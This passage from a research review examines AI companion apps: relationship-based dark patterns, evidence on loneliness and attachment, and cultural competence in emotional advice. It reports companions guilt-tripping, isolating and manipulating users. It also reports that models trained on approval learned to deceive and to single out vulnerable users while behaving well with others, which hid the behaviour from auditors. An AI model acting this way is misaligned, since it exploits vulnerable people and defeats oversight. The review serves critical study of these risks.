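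Hiniker, Chen and colleagues describe seven such patterns in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*. Companions bait users into arguments, isolate them from other people, manufacture intimacy, coax them to keep talking, ask for care, validate them excessively, and "gaslight" them by making them doubt their own judgement. The examples come from the interviews, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and test conversations on Character.AI. When one user worried about a nine o'clock curfew, a romantic companion replied that "just a few more minutes won't hurt."

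The paper suggests how a company could profit from each pattern, but the strength of the evidence varies. The link between quarrels and payment is based on users' reports, and the quotation about free messages running out closely matches one in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, so the two papers probably describe the same person. The paper only predicts that a company might charge for a companion's "deepest, darkest secrets". The evidence on selling gifts for a needy companion is partial, since the Dublin audit found the shops, but nobody has shown that pleas for care increase sales.

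The concept is useful because it identifies what the user stands to lose. But it is easy to apply too broadly, since friends also ask follow-up questions. The clearest case is a quarrel between the user and the companion that ends with the app asking for payment.

### Games and dating apps do it too

Companies could answer that these techniques are not new and that adults choose them. Dating games have long scored affection. Netflix's *Too Hot to Handle* game, for example, has a "relationship meter" that shows how close the player is to each castmate. Brigham and colleagues allow for this argument by calling levels and rewards only "potential" dark patterns and asking whether people interpret human-like features differently in companion apps and in dating games. Reviews in the Dublin audit show that some users enjoy these features. One reviewer praised Replika because it "feels your emotions".

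Comparing companion apps to games and dating apps helps companies less than it seems to, because those products have faced the same criticism. In *Social media's 'harmful' designs to hook children also found in online games*, Murphy (2026) reports on a study by the children's rights group 5Rights that covered games such as *Monopoly Go!* as well as AI apps. In the United States, the dating app company Match Group used notifications about fake admirers to sell subscriptions. It later became subject to a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation.

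A companion also differs from a character in a dating game. The player knows that the meter is part of the game, and the game has no information about her marriage or blood sugar. Replika's maker advertises a companion "who cares" and better mental well-being, so a user has more reason to take the companion's level and mood as facts about a relationship. Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants knew that their companions were software but still felt obliged to comfort them.

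Some purchases can be defended as the user's own choice. If an adult wants to buy a virtual sofa at a clearly stated price, it would be patronising to stop her. But choice requires knowing the price beforehand, and all five apps told users that a feature cost money only after they had tried to use it. The defence is weakest when an app charges users who are already attached to their companion, for example when someone must pay to finish a quarrel she did not start.

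Companies can stay in business without using all of these techniques. Nomi has no relationship levels, games or shop, but it was among the five apps with the most users in the Dublin team's selection.

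## Does simulated warmth make people more dependent or easier to persuade?

Companion apps profit when users become attached, and users seem more likely to become attached to a warm companion than a cold one. But many users come for that warmth, and several experiments suggest that it makes them feel less lonely, at least for a while.

### Relief from loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an earlier study by De Freitas and colleagues, also used Jessie, the chatbot from the farewell experiments. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after a 15-minute activity.

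| Activity | Average loneliness before | Average loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to Jessie | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Jessie and the human partner reduced loneliness by almost the same amount, about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). The change after YouTube was not statistically significant. These groups had only 37 to 58 people each, and the human partner was a stranger doing the same paid task, which is a low standard for human company.

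A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, tested whether the warmth itself helped. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4 and differed mainly in their instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with a caring companion and by 2.1 after a chat with a formal assistant. It did not fall after a chat with a bot that would only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. People also felt more "heard" by the companion, rating it 71 out of 100 compared with 25 for the assistant. Feeling heard accounted for more of the drop in loneliness than how competent the chatbot seemed. The assistant was instructed to avoid emotional replies, so the gap between a companion and an ordinary chatbot is probably smaller. Still, a provider that removed all the warmth would probably remove much of the relief.

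The relief from loneliness doesn't seem to build up much. In a seven-day trial, 314 people talked to Jessie daily, while 362 only answered the loneliness questions. Each chat lowered loneliness by about six points, but the level people reported before chatting fell only gradually over the week, and loneliness fell in the other group too.

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) looked for a longer-lasting effect among 296 first-term university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a supportive chatbot, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), and the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

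Sam failed despite its kind words. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that Sam's messages showed more empathy than the students' did and people's mood improved straight after talking to it. But students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and a third of those with a human partner exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student can become a friend and introduce other friends, which Sam could not do.

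The comparison somewhat favored the human pairs, because they had met briefly in the laboratory. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students were also not very lonely to begin with. A companion may be more useful to someone who has nobody to text, or to the hospital worker whose friends are asleep at four in the morning.

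### Turning the warmth up and down

These trials measured relief but not whether warmth makes people attached. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by varying the strength of a model's relationship-seeking behavior toward its user.

A language model represents the text it is working on as long lists of numbers, known as activations. Kirk and colleagues found a pattern in these numbers, called a steering vector, that makes the model more relationship-seeking. With more of it, the model claims feelings and experiences, confides in users and shows an interest in their lives. The researchers added a chosen amount of the pattern while the model was running:

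new activations = activations + λ × steering vector

The model was Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download and modify. At λ = 0 it behaves as usual, at λ = 1 it is very warm, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. Adjusting λ gives finer control than written instructions, and users can't easily undo the effect through conversation.

The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five values of λ, to either emotional topics or government policy, and to a model that did or did not remember earlier chats. They talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

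People who talked to the warm versions (λ above 0) felt more attached than those who talked to the cold ones (λ below 0). On 100-point scales, they scored 10.3 points higher on feeling understood, 6.0 points higher on separation distress (sadness when conversations ended) and 5.8 points higher on inclination to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5, because the warmest version put some people off.

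The warm versions also became less enjoyable with time. They were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Separation distress rose over the same month. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the gap between "liking" and "wanting" in addiction, where people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less.

About 23% of participants showed this combination of rising distress and falling enjoyment. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed it. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one more for every 11. This is good evidence that warmth can cause attachment, but two trends in questionnaire answers don't amount to a diagnosis of addiction. Distress also rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access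 to the model, and some sadness at an ending is normal.

The wellbeing results are more worrying than the sadness. Warm versions improved people's mood slightly just after a chat, but after a month they had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed government policy. That difference is too small for one person to notice, but an app that sells emotional support should at least do more for emotional health than conversations about policy.

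Memory mattered less than warmth. Participants clearly noticed when the model remembered them, and it then seemed a little more like a friend, but memory had no significant effect on enjoyment or wellbeing. Memory mattered most in the ZifaCorp tests, but a language model scored those. Kirk and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they asked the people who were having the conversations.

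The trial compared warm versions with deliberately cold ones, so making an ordinary chatbot a little warmer probably has a smaller effect. But participants had short conversations with a model they had not chosen. Someone who designs her own companion and talks to it for hours may become much more attached.

### What the ChatGPT trial can and cannot show

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that people often cite as evidence that chatbots cause loneliness. The 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, each combining text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

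People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more talkative, so the trial does not show that the extra time caused these outcomes. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The season or the holidays could have caused them instead.

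The comparisons between the randomly assigned groups are more reliable, and they suggest that warmth doesn't always create dependence. For the same amount of use, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than people who typed. But adjusting for time removes any dependence that came from talking longer, and the engaging voice did keep people talking longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text). Emotional dependence was also very low after the first week, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

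Averages may miss the small group of users who matter most. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to look for emotional content in more than three million real conversations. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, most rarely or never showed signs such as seeking support or expressing affection. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. A company could therefore truthfully report that emotional use is rare even if a small group depended on its product every day.

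### Do chatbots replace other people?

A person can come to rely on a companion by turning to it first, even without feeling distressed when it is away. Shi, Fang and colleagues tested this in two experiments (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 2026). People chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to talk to one or the other for five minutes. They rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had wanted a human.

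Shi and colleagues also examined the 28-day ChatGPT trial and found that daily use shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. In the same trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues found less emotional dependence after personal conversations than after open-ended ones. The two results are compatible because the dependence scale measures distress and need, while Shi and colleagues asked whom people would rather talk to. A user who calmly stops confiding in her friends would still score low on the dependence scale.

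A trial that took AI away from people suggests that using it affects behaviour as well as preferences. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with software blocking more than thirty of them. Compared with the one-day group, those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Their working hours did not change significantly. Two weeks after the trial they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 of the 625 answered that survey.

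These effects are small, and participants knew they were giving something up, which may have prompted them to call a friend. Of the participants, 84% used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and some said that without it they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. Chatbots may therefore reduce human contact just by being useful, and making them colder would not fix this.

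Most evidence about dedicated companions is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less interaction with people. But illness or a divorce could also lead someone to see fewer friends, feel worse and use a companion more.

Dunigan Folk, a psychologist who studies chatbots and loneliness, told 404 Media that chatbot use and loneliness seem to predict each other over time. He would not call this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could explain it, but he suggested that chatbots may be "social junk food". The comparison fits the trials fairly well, since they found short-term relief and little lasting benefit.

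### Who becomes dependent?

In the ChatGPT trial, people who tended to become strongly attached to others ended up lonelier, and people who had used companion apps before ended up more dependent. Using companion apps may have made people more likely to rely on chatbots, or people who were already likely to rely on chatbots may have been drawn to companion apps.

Romance may be less central to dependence than one would expect. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the roles that companions play in 248,830 Reddit posts. Users described strong attachment to romantic partners, but they mentioned disruption to their daily lives more often with "coach" and "guardian" companions. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 334 Reddit entries about addictive use. Some people were hooked on a companion's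 company, while others could not stop writing themselves into stories or asking one question after another. All three groups could get exactly what they wanted with almost no effort.

Reddit is useful for finding unusual cases but not for estimating how common they are. Surveys can also mislead, because respondents and researchers may mean different things by dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani et al., 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 described themselves as dependent, yet they did not score as dependent on existing scales. They mostly agreed that they used chatbots to make life easier and mostly disagreed that they used them to manage their feelings. Many young people who say they depend on AI may mean that they can no longer do tasks such as writing an email without it. That is a real concern, but surveys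 that combine it with emotional dependence will overstate how many people are attached to a companion.

### How training can make a chatbot clingy

A chatbot can learn to cling to users without anyone writing an instruction to do so. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further with rewards. The model produces replies, something scores them, and the software changes the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In simplified form:

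change in a reply's likelihood ∝ its reward − the average reward

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The reward might be a rating from a paid tester, a thumbs-up from a user, or a sign that the user kept talking. Anything the developer leaves out of the reward, such as whether the user got enough sleep, does not affect this step.

If a company trained its AI companion by rewarding each reply for the number of messages the user sent afterwards, the companion would learn to use the "one more thing" hook from the farewell experiment more often, even if every engineer at the company would have refused to write it.

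The companion firm Chai described training of this kind in 2023, in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. Chai used signals from users' behaviour to train a second model to predict which replies were engaging, then used that model to pick the best of several candidate replies. In tests on new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. People also talk for longer when a conversation is better, so these figures don't show that the replies were manipulative. In the later farewell audit, five apps gave manipulative replies, and Chai did so least often.

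Williams and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence that rewards can teach manipulation. They trained models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive to get it, which Phang and colleagues cite as a case of "social reward hacking". Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. An auditor who tested such a companion with ordinary users could easily miss the problem. Real people may be harder to fool than simulated ones, but a companion with a long memory would also have more information for working out who is vulnerable.

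Kirk and colleagues have since found that even honest ratings can mislead developers, because testers usually judge a model after a single conversation, when warmth is most appealing. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would see the 11-point advantage but miss its later decline to 4 points. Ratings collected after a month would partly correct this. Counting return visits might not correct it, because people can want to come back to something they enjoy less.

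The same researchers tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model behaved like Llama at λ = 0.28, below the 0.5 that produced the most attachment. Ratings that reward warmth could explain this trend, but companies also make chatbots friendlier on purpose, and the trend alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

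### Does knowing someone make persuasion easier?

Companions hold a great deal of information that a salesperson or a political campaign would like to have, but studies disagree about how much it helps to persuade people. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In 2024, Matz and colleagues matched messages written by ChatGPT to people's psychological profiles, such as their personality or political ideology. The matched messages had significantly more influence than generic ones, including on how much people were willing to pay or donate. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations about political issues. They found that tailoring arguments to people's demographic details or existing opinions had only a small effect, and that how developers trained and prompted the model mattered more.

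The results probably differ largely because the studies compared different things. Someone writing a message in advance can't respond to the reader's reactions, so a profile supplies information the writer would otherwise lack. In a conversation, a chatbot can answer a person's objections even if it knew nothing about her at the start, so a profile adds less. The studies also measured different outcomes. Matz and colleagues partly measured how persuasive people found a message, and it is easier to make a message seem persuasive than to change someone's politics.

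Neither study gave the model the kind of information a companion has. A model can learn little about how to influence the hospital worker from her age and voting habits. Her companion can draw on the fact that Dan has moved out and that she is often awake and alone at four in the morning, so it could tailor both its argument and its timing. The small effect of demographic details is therefore weak evidence that intimate details would also have a small effect.

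The studies also tested persuasion by an unfamiliar source, not by a companion that people already knew and trusted. Akbulut and colleagues' own trial comes closer to testing a familiar companion, because 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a detailed personal questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated contact than on personalisation, though personalisation did affect some attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information.

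By the fifth day these participants had some history with the chatbot, but the trial measured how they responded to its advice, not whether it could sell them something or change their vote. Five days is also far shorter than the years some people spend with a companion.

Kirk and colleagues measured a related outcome, reliance, which covers wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice or information. The warm versions raised reliance by only 2.7 points out of 100, but discussing emotional topics raised it by 8.6, and that gap grew over the month. Memory made little difference to attachment in the same trial. If reliance makes people easier to persuade, which the trial did not test, a companion could gain influence through months of personal conversation even if the provider never profiled the user.

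However, people do not follow a chatbot's advice blindly. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people mostly rejected moral advice when the AI justified it badly. A companion that lacked good arguments might therefore struggle to persuade a stranger, but the experiment does not show whether someone who loved the companion would be as critical.

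## How well do the models understand emotional norms in different cultures?

People who discuss emotional topics with a chatbot come to rely on it more, so it matters whose ideas about family and emotions its advice reflects. Emotion norms are a culture's expectations about showing feelings. A companion is culturally competent if it can recognise the norms that matter to a particular user and respond suitably without stereotyping them.

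Understanding emotional norms in different cultures takes three abilities. The model must know the norm, such as the expectation in many families that adult children obey their parents. It must notice whether the norm matters to this user, who may give only indirect cues. It must also adapt its reply to that person rather than to a typical member of their group. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a classification of language models' skills, adds the habit of questioning one's own cultural assumptions. These are easy to miss because advice can depend on them without mentioning culture.

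### Refusing a parent's wish

Suppose a 30-year-old woman tells her AI companion that her father wants her to turn down a job in another city. She wants the job, but nobody in her family says no to him.

The companion might tell her that it is her life and that she should set boundaries. This neutral-sounding advice assumes that her own wishes should settle the matter. If refusing would also turn her mother and brothers against her, she could lose relationships she values more than the job. *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter* (Liu, Arnaout et al., 2025) gives a more extreme example. In a culture that puts the family before the individual, advice to cut ties with relatives could seem offensive or immoral if it ignores the importance of family duty.

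The companion might instead assume that duty comes first and help her decline the job politely. That would show some knowledge of family norms but ignore what she said she wanted. She may have turned to a companion because everyone around her would tell her to obey. In *The Typing Cure* (2024), an interview study of people who used chatbots for mental health support, participants said the advice often felt like a translation of stereotypical American responses. Some found this unhelpful when they were in need, but others welcomed it on subjects stigmatized in their own culture.

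A better reply would acknowledge that she is torn, then ask what worries her most about refusing. If she fears hurting her father, the companion could help her explain her decision gently. If she depends on his money, she needs a practical plan first. If she decides that his approval matters more than the job, the companion has no reason to talk her out of it. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) similarly proposes that AI systems in general switch between learning from people and responding to them, because cultures keep changing and no fixed store of knowledge can cover everyone.

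Asking questions also has drawbacks. Someone in distress may want comfort first, and each answer gives the provider more information about her. If her father might hurt her, her safety comes first. But bad advice about a parent could affect her for years, and a short question that takes her a few seconds to answer could help prevent it.

There is some evidence that current models tend towards individualist advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ten dilemmas about family, marriage, work and health, on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (the group comes first) to 5 (the individual comes first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. The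 gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Among the topics, the gap was widest on women's careers after marriage and on arranged marriage. On whether to challenge a manager, the advice was slightly more deferential than the survey answers.

The size of these gaps is doubtful. A 4 from a language model judging advice may not mean the same as a 4 calculated from a survey. The local standard for each dilemma was based on a single survey question, so attitudes to divorce stood in for attitudes to arranged marriage. Japan also scored as more individualist than the United States in the survey. Because the models' advice to Japanese users was more group-minded than the survey answers, Jeripity Venkata concludes that it reflects an outdated stereotype of Japan. It is at least as likely that the chosen questions measure individualism badly.

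Comparing the models' advice across languages is more convincing because it does not depend on the survey. When the user named a country and wrote in its language instead of English, Claude's advice became slightly more family-minded and Gemini's slightly more individualist, while GPT-5.4's did not change significantly. A companion's advice about the job could therefore depend on the user's language and on which model the provider uses.

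### How strongly people show their feelings

Psychologists call emotions that bind people together "engaging" and emotions that assert the self "disengaging". Closeness, friendly feelings, guilt and shame are engaging. Pride, self-esteem, anger and frustration are disengaging. Guilt is engaging because it reminds people what they owe others.

In a 2024 study, Cristina Salvador and colleagues asked 598 European Americans and Latin Americans to rate, from 1 to 6, how strongly they would express these eight emotions and four basic ones in four everyday situations. Latin Americans said they would express engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans said the opposite.

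Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, gave the same survey to six language models and had each one answer as a European American, a Mexican and a Chilean. The Latin American versions were in Spanish, as in the human study. They collected 190 answers to every prompt, or 164,160 in all, to compare the spread of answers as well as the averages.

All six models reversed the European American pattern, expressing engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones. They all got the Latin American pattern right, but this is less impressive because they gave every group the same ordering. Most also exaggerated the friendliness of the European American persona in particular. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be responsible, because it rewards models for expressing warmth towards the person they are talking to. The study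 did not test this, but the explanation would fit the evidence that such ratings favour warmth.

The researchers then scored each model from −9 to 9 against the main patterns in the human data. A model gained a point for each pattern it reproduced and lost one for each it significantly reversed. They also repeated the Latin American part with English prompts.

| Model | Score with Spanish prompts for Latin Americans | Score with English prompts |
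|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 2 |

A model can get a positive score without knowing much about culture, because several of the patterns hold for both groups, such as expressing positive emotions more strongly than negative ones. By a rough calculation, a model that ignored the personas and gave the same warm answers for everyone would score about 3. With Spanish prompts, only Qwen scored higher.

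English prompts doubled the average score, from 2.3 to 4.7. This is surprising because Spanish is one of the languages with the most training text. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that English text may contain more information about how Latin Americans express emotion, and that many Latin Americans are bilingual. A company cannot assume that a companion understands Mexican users just because it speaks fluent Spanish.

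The models' answers also varied far less than people's. The researchers measured this with the effective number of ratings in use:

effective number = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

Here p is the share of answers at each point on the scale. The result is 6 if answers are spread evenly over all six points and 1 if they are all the same. People averaged 4.94 in the United States and 5.26 in both Mexico and Chile. The models averaged 2.79 for the United States, 3.3 for Mexico and 3.23 for Chile. The models' answers also correlated more strongly with each other's (0.72 on average) than with people's (0.47).

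A companion talks to one user at a time, so it doesn't need to reproduce the range of answers found in a whole population. But if a model simulates 190 Mexicans and nearly all of them answer alike, the result is close to a stereotype, and the model may not account for a real Mexican who differs. Raising the models' randomness setting did not solve the problem. Qwen's answers became more varied, but its score fell from 4 to 1.

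The format of the questions explains part of the problem. When the models chose which of two people would be more expressive, four of the six correctly chose the Latin American more often than not. But when they chose between two emotions for a European American, five still favoured the engaging one, and only Gemini switched to the other.

The study tested how models respond when playing a person, not how they comfort one, so it is mainly evidence about the first ability, knowing the norm. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have taken other cultural tests, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of this survey with them.

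### Recognising feelings across languages

A companion also has to infer a user's feelings from what she describes. A room hung with white lanterns suggests mourning to many people in East Asia, while people elsewhere may find it peaceful or festive. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,566 such scenes, each in seven languages. At least five native speakers of each language chose the likely emotion from a list of 14, and the majority's choice counted as the correct answer.

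Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the 17 models on the text scenes, averaging 47.3%, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The researchers kept scenes on which they expected cultures to disagree, so models probably do better with everyday messages. The differences between languages are more worrying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.8% in English but 29.6% in Japanese.

The models favoured intense emotions such as surprise and anger over quiet ones. In the Japanese text scenes, they especially under-predicted sadness and embarrassment. A companion with this bias could take a Japanese user's embarrassment for anger and try to calm her down when she would rather change the subject.

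*CULEMO* (2025), another test of emotion across cultures, also found that models do best with cultures that appear often in their training data. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' result seems to contradict this, since the models were wrong about European Americans, who appear in that data more than almost anyone. Both findings could be right, because recognising what someone feels is different from knowing how openly people show it. Training a model to sound friendly could distort the second more than the first.

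Changing the language of the prompt doesn't reliably help. On Japanese scenes with pictures, Gemma 3 27B scored 30.5% with a Japanese prompt, 39.3% with an Arabic one and 44.1% with an English one. *ArtECulture* (2026), which tests how models interpret emotion in images, likewise concludes that prompt language alone cannot explain the gaps between cultures. According to *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), a review of the field, training on more languages does not automatically produce cultural competence.

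### Noticing what users only hint at

Few people begin a conversation by announcing their culture. To test whether models can pick up indirect signs of it, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026), in *CCBENCH*, created 60 fictional users, ten from each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. They took each culture's health-related values and norms from profiles written by culture experts. Each user then accepted (+1) or rejected (−1) each value at random, and the score for a norm was the average of the values behind it:

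norm score = sum of its values' scores ÷ number of values

Users with a positive score follow the norm, those with a negative score avoid it, and those with a score of zero are neutral. For example, the Afghan norm of hesitating to ask questions depends on respect for authority and politeness. Users who accept both values hesitate, those who reject both do not, and those who accept only one are neutral. Two users from the same culture can therefore want opposite things.

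GPT-5.2 wrote 18 past conversations for each user. The users never said where they came from, but they might greet the AI with "Namaste", mention that they eat halal food or defer to their elders. The tested models read these conversations and answered 52 real questions from health forums, which made 3,120 combinations of user and question. GPT-5.2 then checked each answer against a list of adjustments that would suit that user.

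| Model | Adjusted to norms the user follows | Adjusted to norms the user avoids | All norms | Competence score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.5% | 51.7% | 28.7% | 0.115 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 6.2% | 43.7% | 24.2% | 0.109 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 45.3% | 24.5% | 0.088 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.4% | 46.0% | 24.7% | 0.080 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 2.6% | 37.9% | 19.8% | 0.049 |

The competence score combines the first two columns so that a model cannot do well by being good at only one of them:

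competence = 2 × follow rate × avoid rate ÷ (follow rate + avoid rate)

The paper's headline figure of 20–30% covers all norms together and makes the models look better than the competence scores do. The rate is higher for norms that users avoid, but little of this comes from picking up users' preferences from past conversations. GPT-5.2 reached 47.3% on these norms without seeing any past conversations, and reading them added only 4.4 percentage points. For example, a standard Western answer doesn't mention consulting one's elders, so it happens to suit a user who doesn't want to consult them.

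Besides failing to notice the cues, the models seem to have trouble adapting their advice. Even when the researchers told the models which norms each user followed, GPT-5.2 adjusted to 22.2% of those norms and Gemini to 26.7%.

But the checklist is also very demanding. A good doctor answering a question about a rash would not mention every custom that matters to the patient, and might lose marks on this checklist for leaving some out. GPT-5.2 also wrote the conversations and the checklists and marked all the answers, including its own. It agreed with two human annotators 64% and 62% of the time, while they agreed with each other 74% of the time. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than the percentage scores.

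Models may do better when users say plainly what they need. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in 14,610 simulated conversations set in ten parts of East and Southeast Asia. Each simulated user reveals the situation over several messages, and the model never sees the list of taboos that the judge uses. In one conversation, a young Chinese Singaporean woman has to hold a funeral rite for her mother in a small flat, between night shifts and without disturbing the neighbours. The assistant produced a timetable and a list of tasks for relatives, and the judge gave it 4 or 5 out of 5 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. However, she had named the rite, so the assistant needed to know about it but did not have to guess that it mattered to her.

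### Comfort in the user's own language

Writing fluently in a language is easier than comforting someone in it. *SPLIT* (Chorna, 2026) compared three models' replies to 500 messages about stress, panic, loneliness, displacement and tension, in English and Ukrainian. A native Ukrainian speaker rated a sample of 300 replies from 1 to 5. On fit with the user's language and background, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.7 in English and 2.5 in Ukrainian, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 3.26 in English and 2.16 in Ukrainian. DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly higher in Ukrainian (3.74) than in English (3.54).

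The study is limited because one rater's opinion cannot show how Ukrainians in general would react, and because GPT-4o wrote the messages. But DeepSeek's result suggests that quality does not have to drop. Chorna also had three language models score the replies, and their scores for cultural fit differed from the human rater's. This is a reason for caution about the many cultural tests in which a language model is the only judge.

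Models can also offer the wrong amount of comfort. Emotional validation means telling someone that her feelings make sense. It often helps, but it can sound hollow after every remark, and norms about how listeners should respond differ between languages. Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *I Understand How You Feel*, asked two small models when a reply in English or Japanese should validate the speaker. On 200 messages, half of them labelled as calling for validation, Llama 3.1 8B recommended it for more than nine in ten. People agreed only moderately about when to validate, so some errors are excusable, but a model that recommends validation for nearly every message is barely distinguishing between them. Larger models may be more selective.

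### Why a cultural persona is not enough

Developers could try to solve these problems by telling the model to play someone from the user's culture. Liu and colleagues tested this with 462 Reddit posts by distressed people from Arabic, Chinese, German or Jewish backgrounds. Three small models replied in several ways, and another language model rated the replies.

Playing someone from the same culture raised each model's average score for cultural awareness, but lowered the score for emotional support in seven of the twelve combinations of model and culture. The strongest model, Aya Expanse 8B, did best when it was given the role along with guidelines from cross-cultural counselling and a list of the cultural cues in each post. It then scored 4.51 out of 5 overall, compared with 4.05 for the role alone and 3.98 for no adaptation. Evaluators from the four cultures also preferred replies that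 drew on the listed cues, though only two evaluators from each culture made this comparison.

People had picked out those cues by hand, so the experiment shows only that models can use cues once somebody has found them. A companion would have to find the cues itself, which models did very badly in Varadarajan and colleagues' test.

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, found that a model answering in English under the persona of a native speaker of another language does not reproduce the answers it gives in that language. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions about friends, family, relationships and work. In one condition, the model answered in a language such as Korean, and software translated the answer into English. In the other, it answered in English as "a native Korean speaker".

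The persona's answers contained more warm and sociable words, but less attention to the other person's feelings and less concrete help. When the models had to choose a course of action, they recommended confrontation in 34.1% of ordinary English answers, 32.3% of persona answers and 28.8% of answers in other languages. By that measure, the persona closed only about a third of the gap between ordinary English and the other languages. In one example, a woman complains that her boyfriend always answers criticism with "I didn't mean to". In the Korean answer, she says she hopes he won't take her words as an attack, while in the persona's answer she demands that he take responsibility.

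Won and Hu caution that the study doesn't show which answer real Korean speakers would prefer. The questions also came from an English-language forum, so they may reflect English speakers' ideas of what counts as a problem. The other results are also inconclusive, since English prompts matched Latin Americans better than Spanish prompts did. For now, developers cannot assume that a persona or the user's own language will produce suitable advice.

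Another, simpler problem with personas is that "native Korean speaker" covers both a teenager in Seoul and a farmer in his eighties, who may disagree about nearly everything a companion would discuss. The instruction also specifies whom the model should sound like, but not what the user needs. A character with a Korean name and life story could still give the woman with the job offer the same advice about boundaries.

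### Does testing by nationality itself stereotype people?

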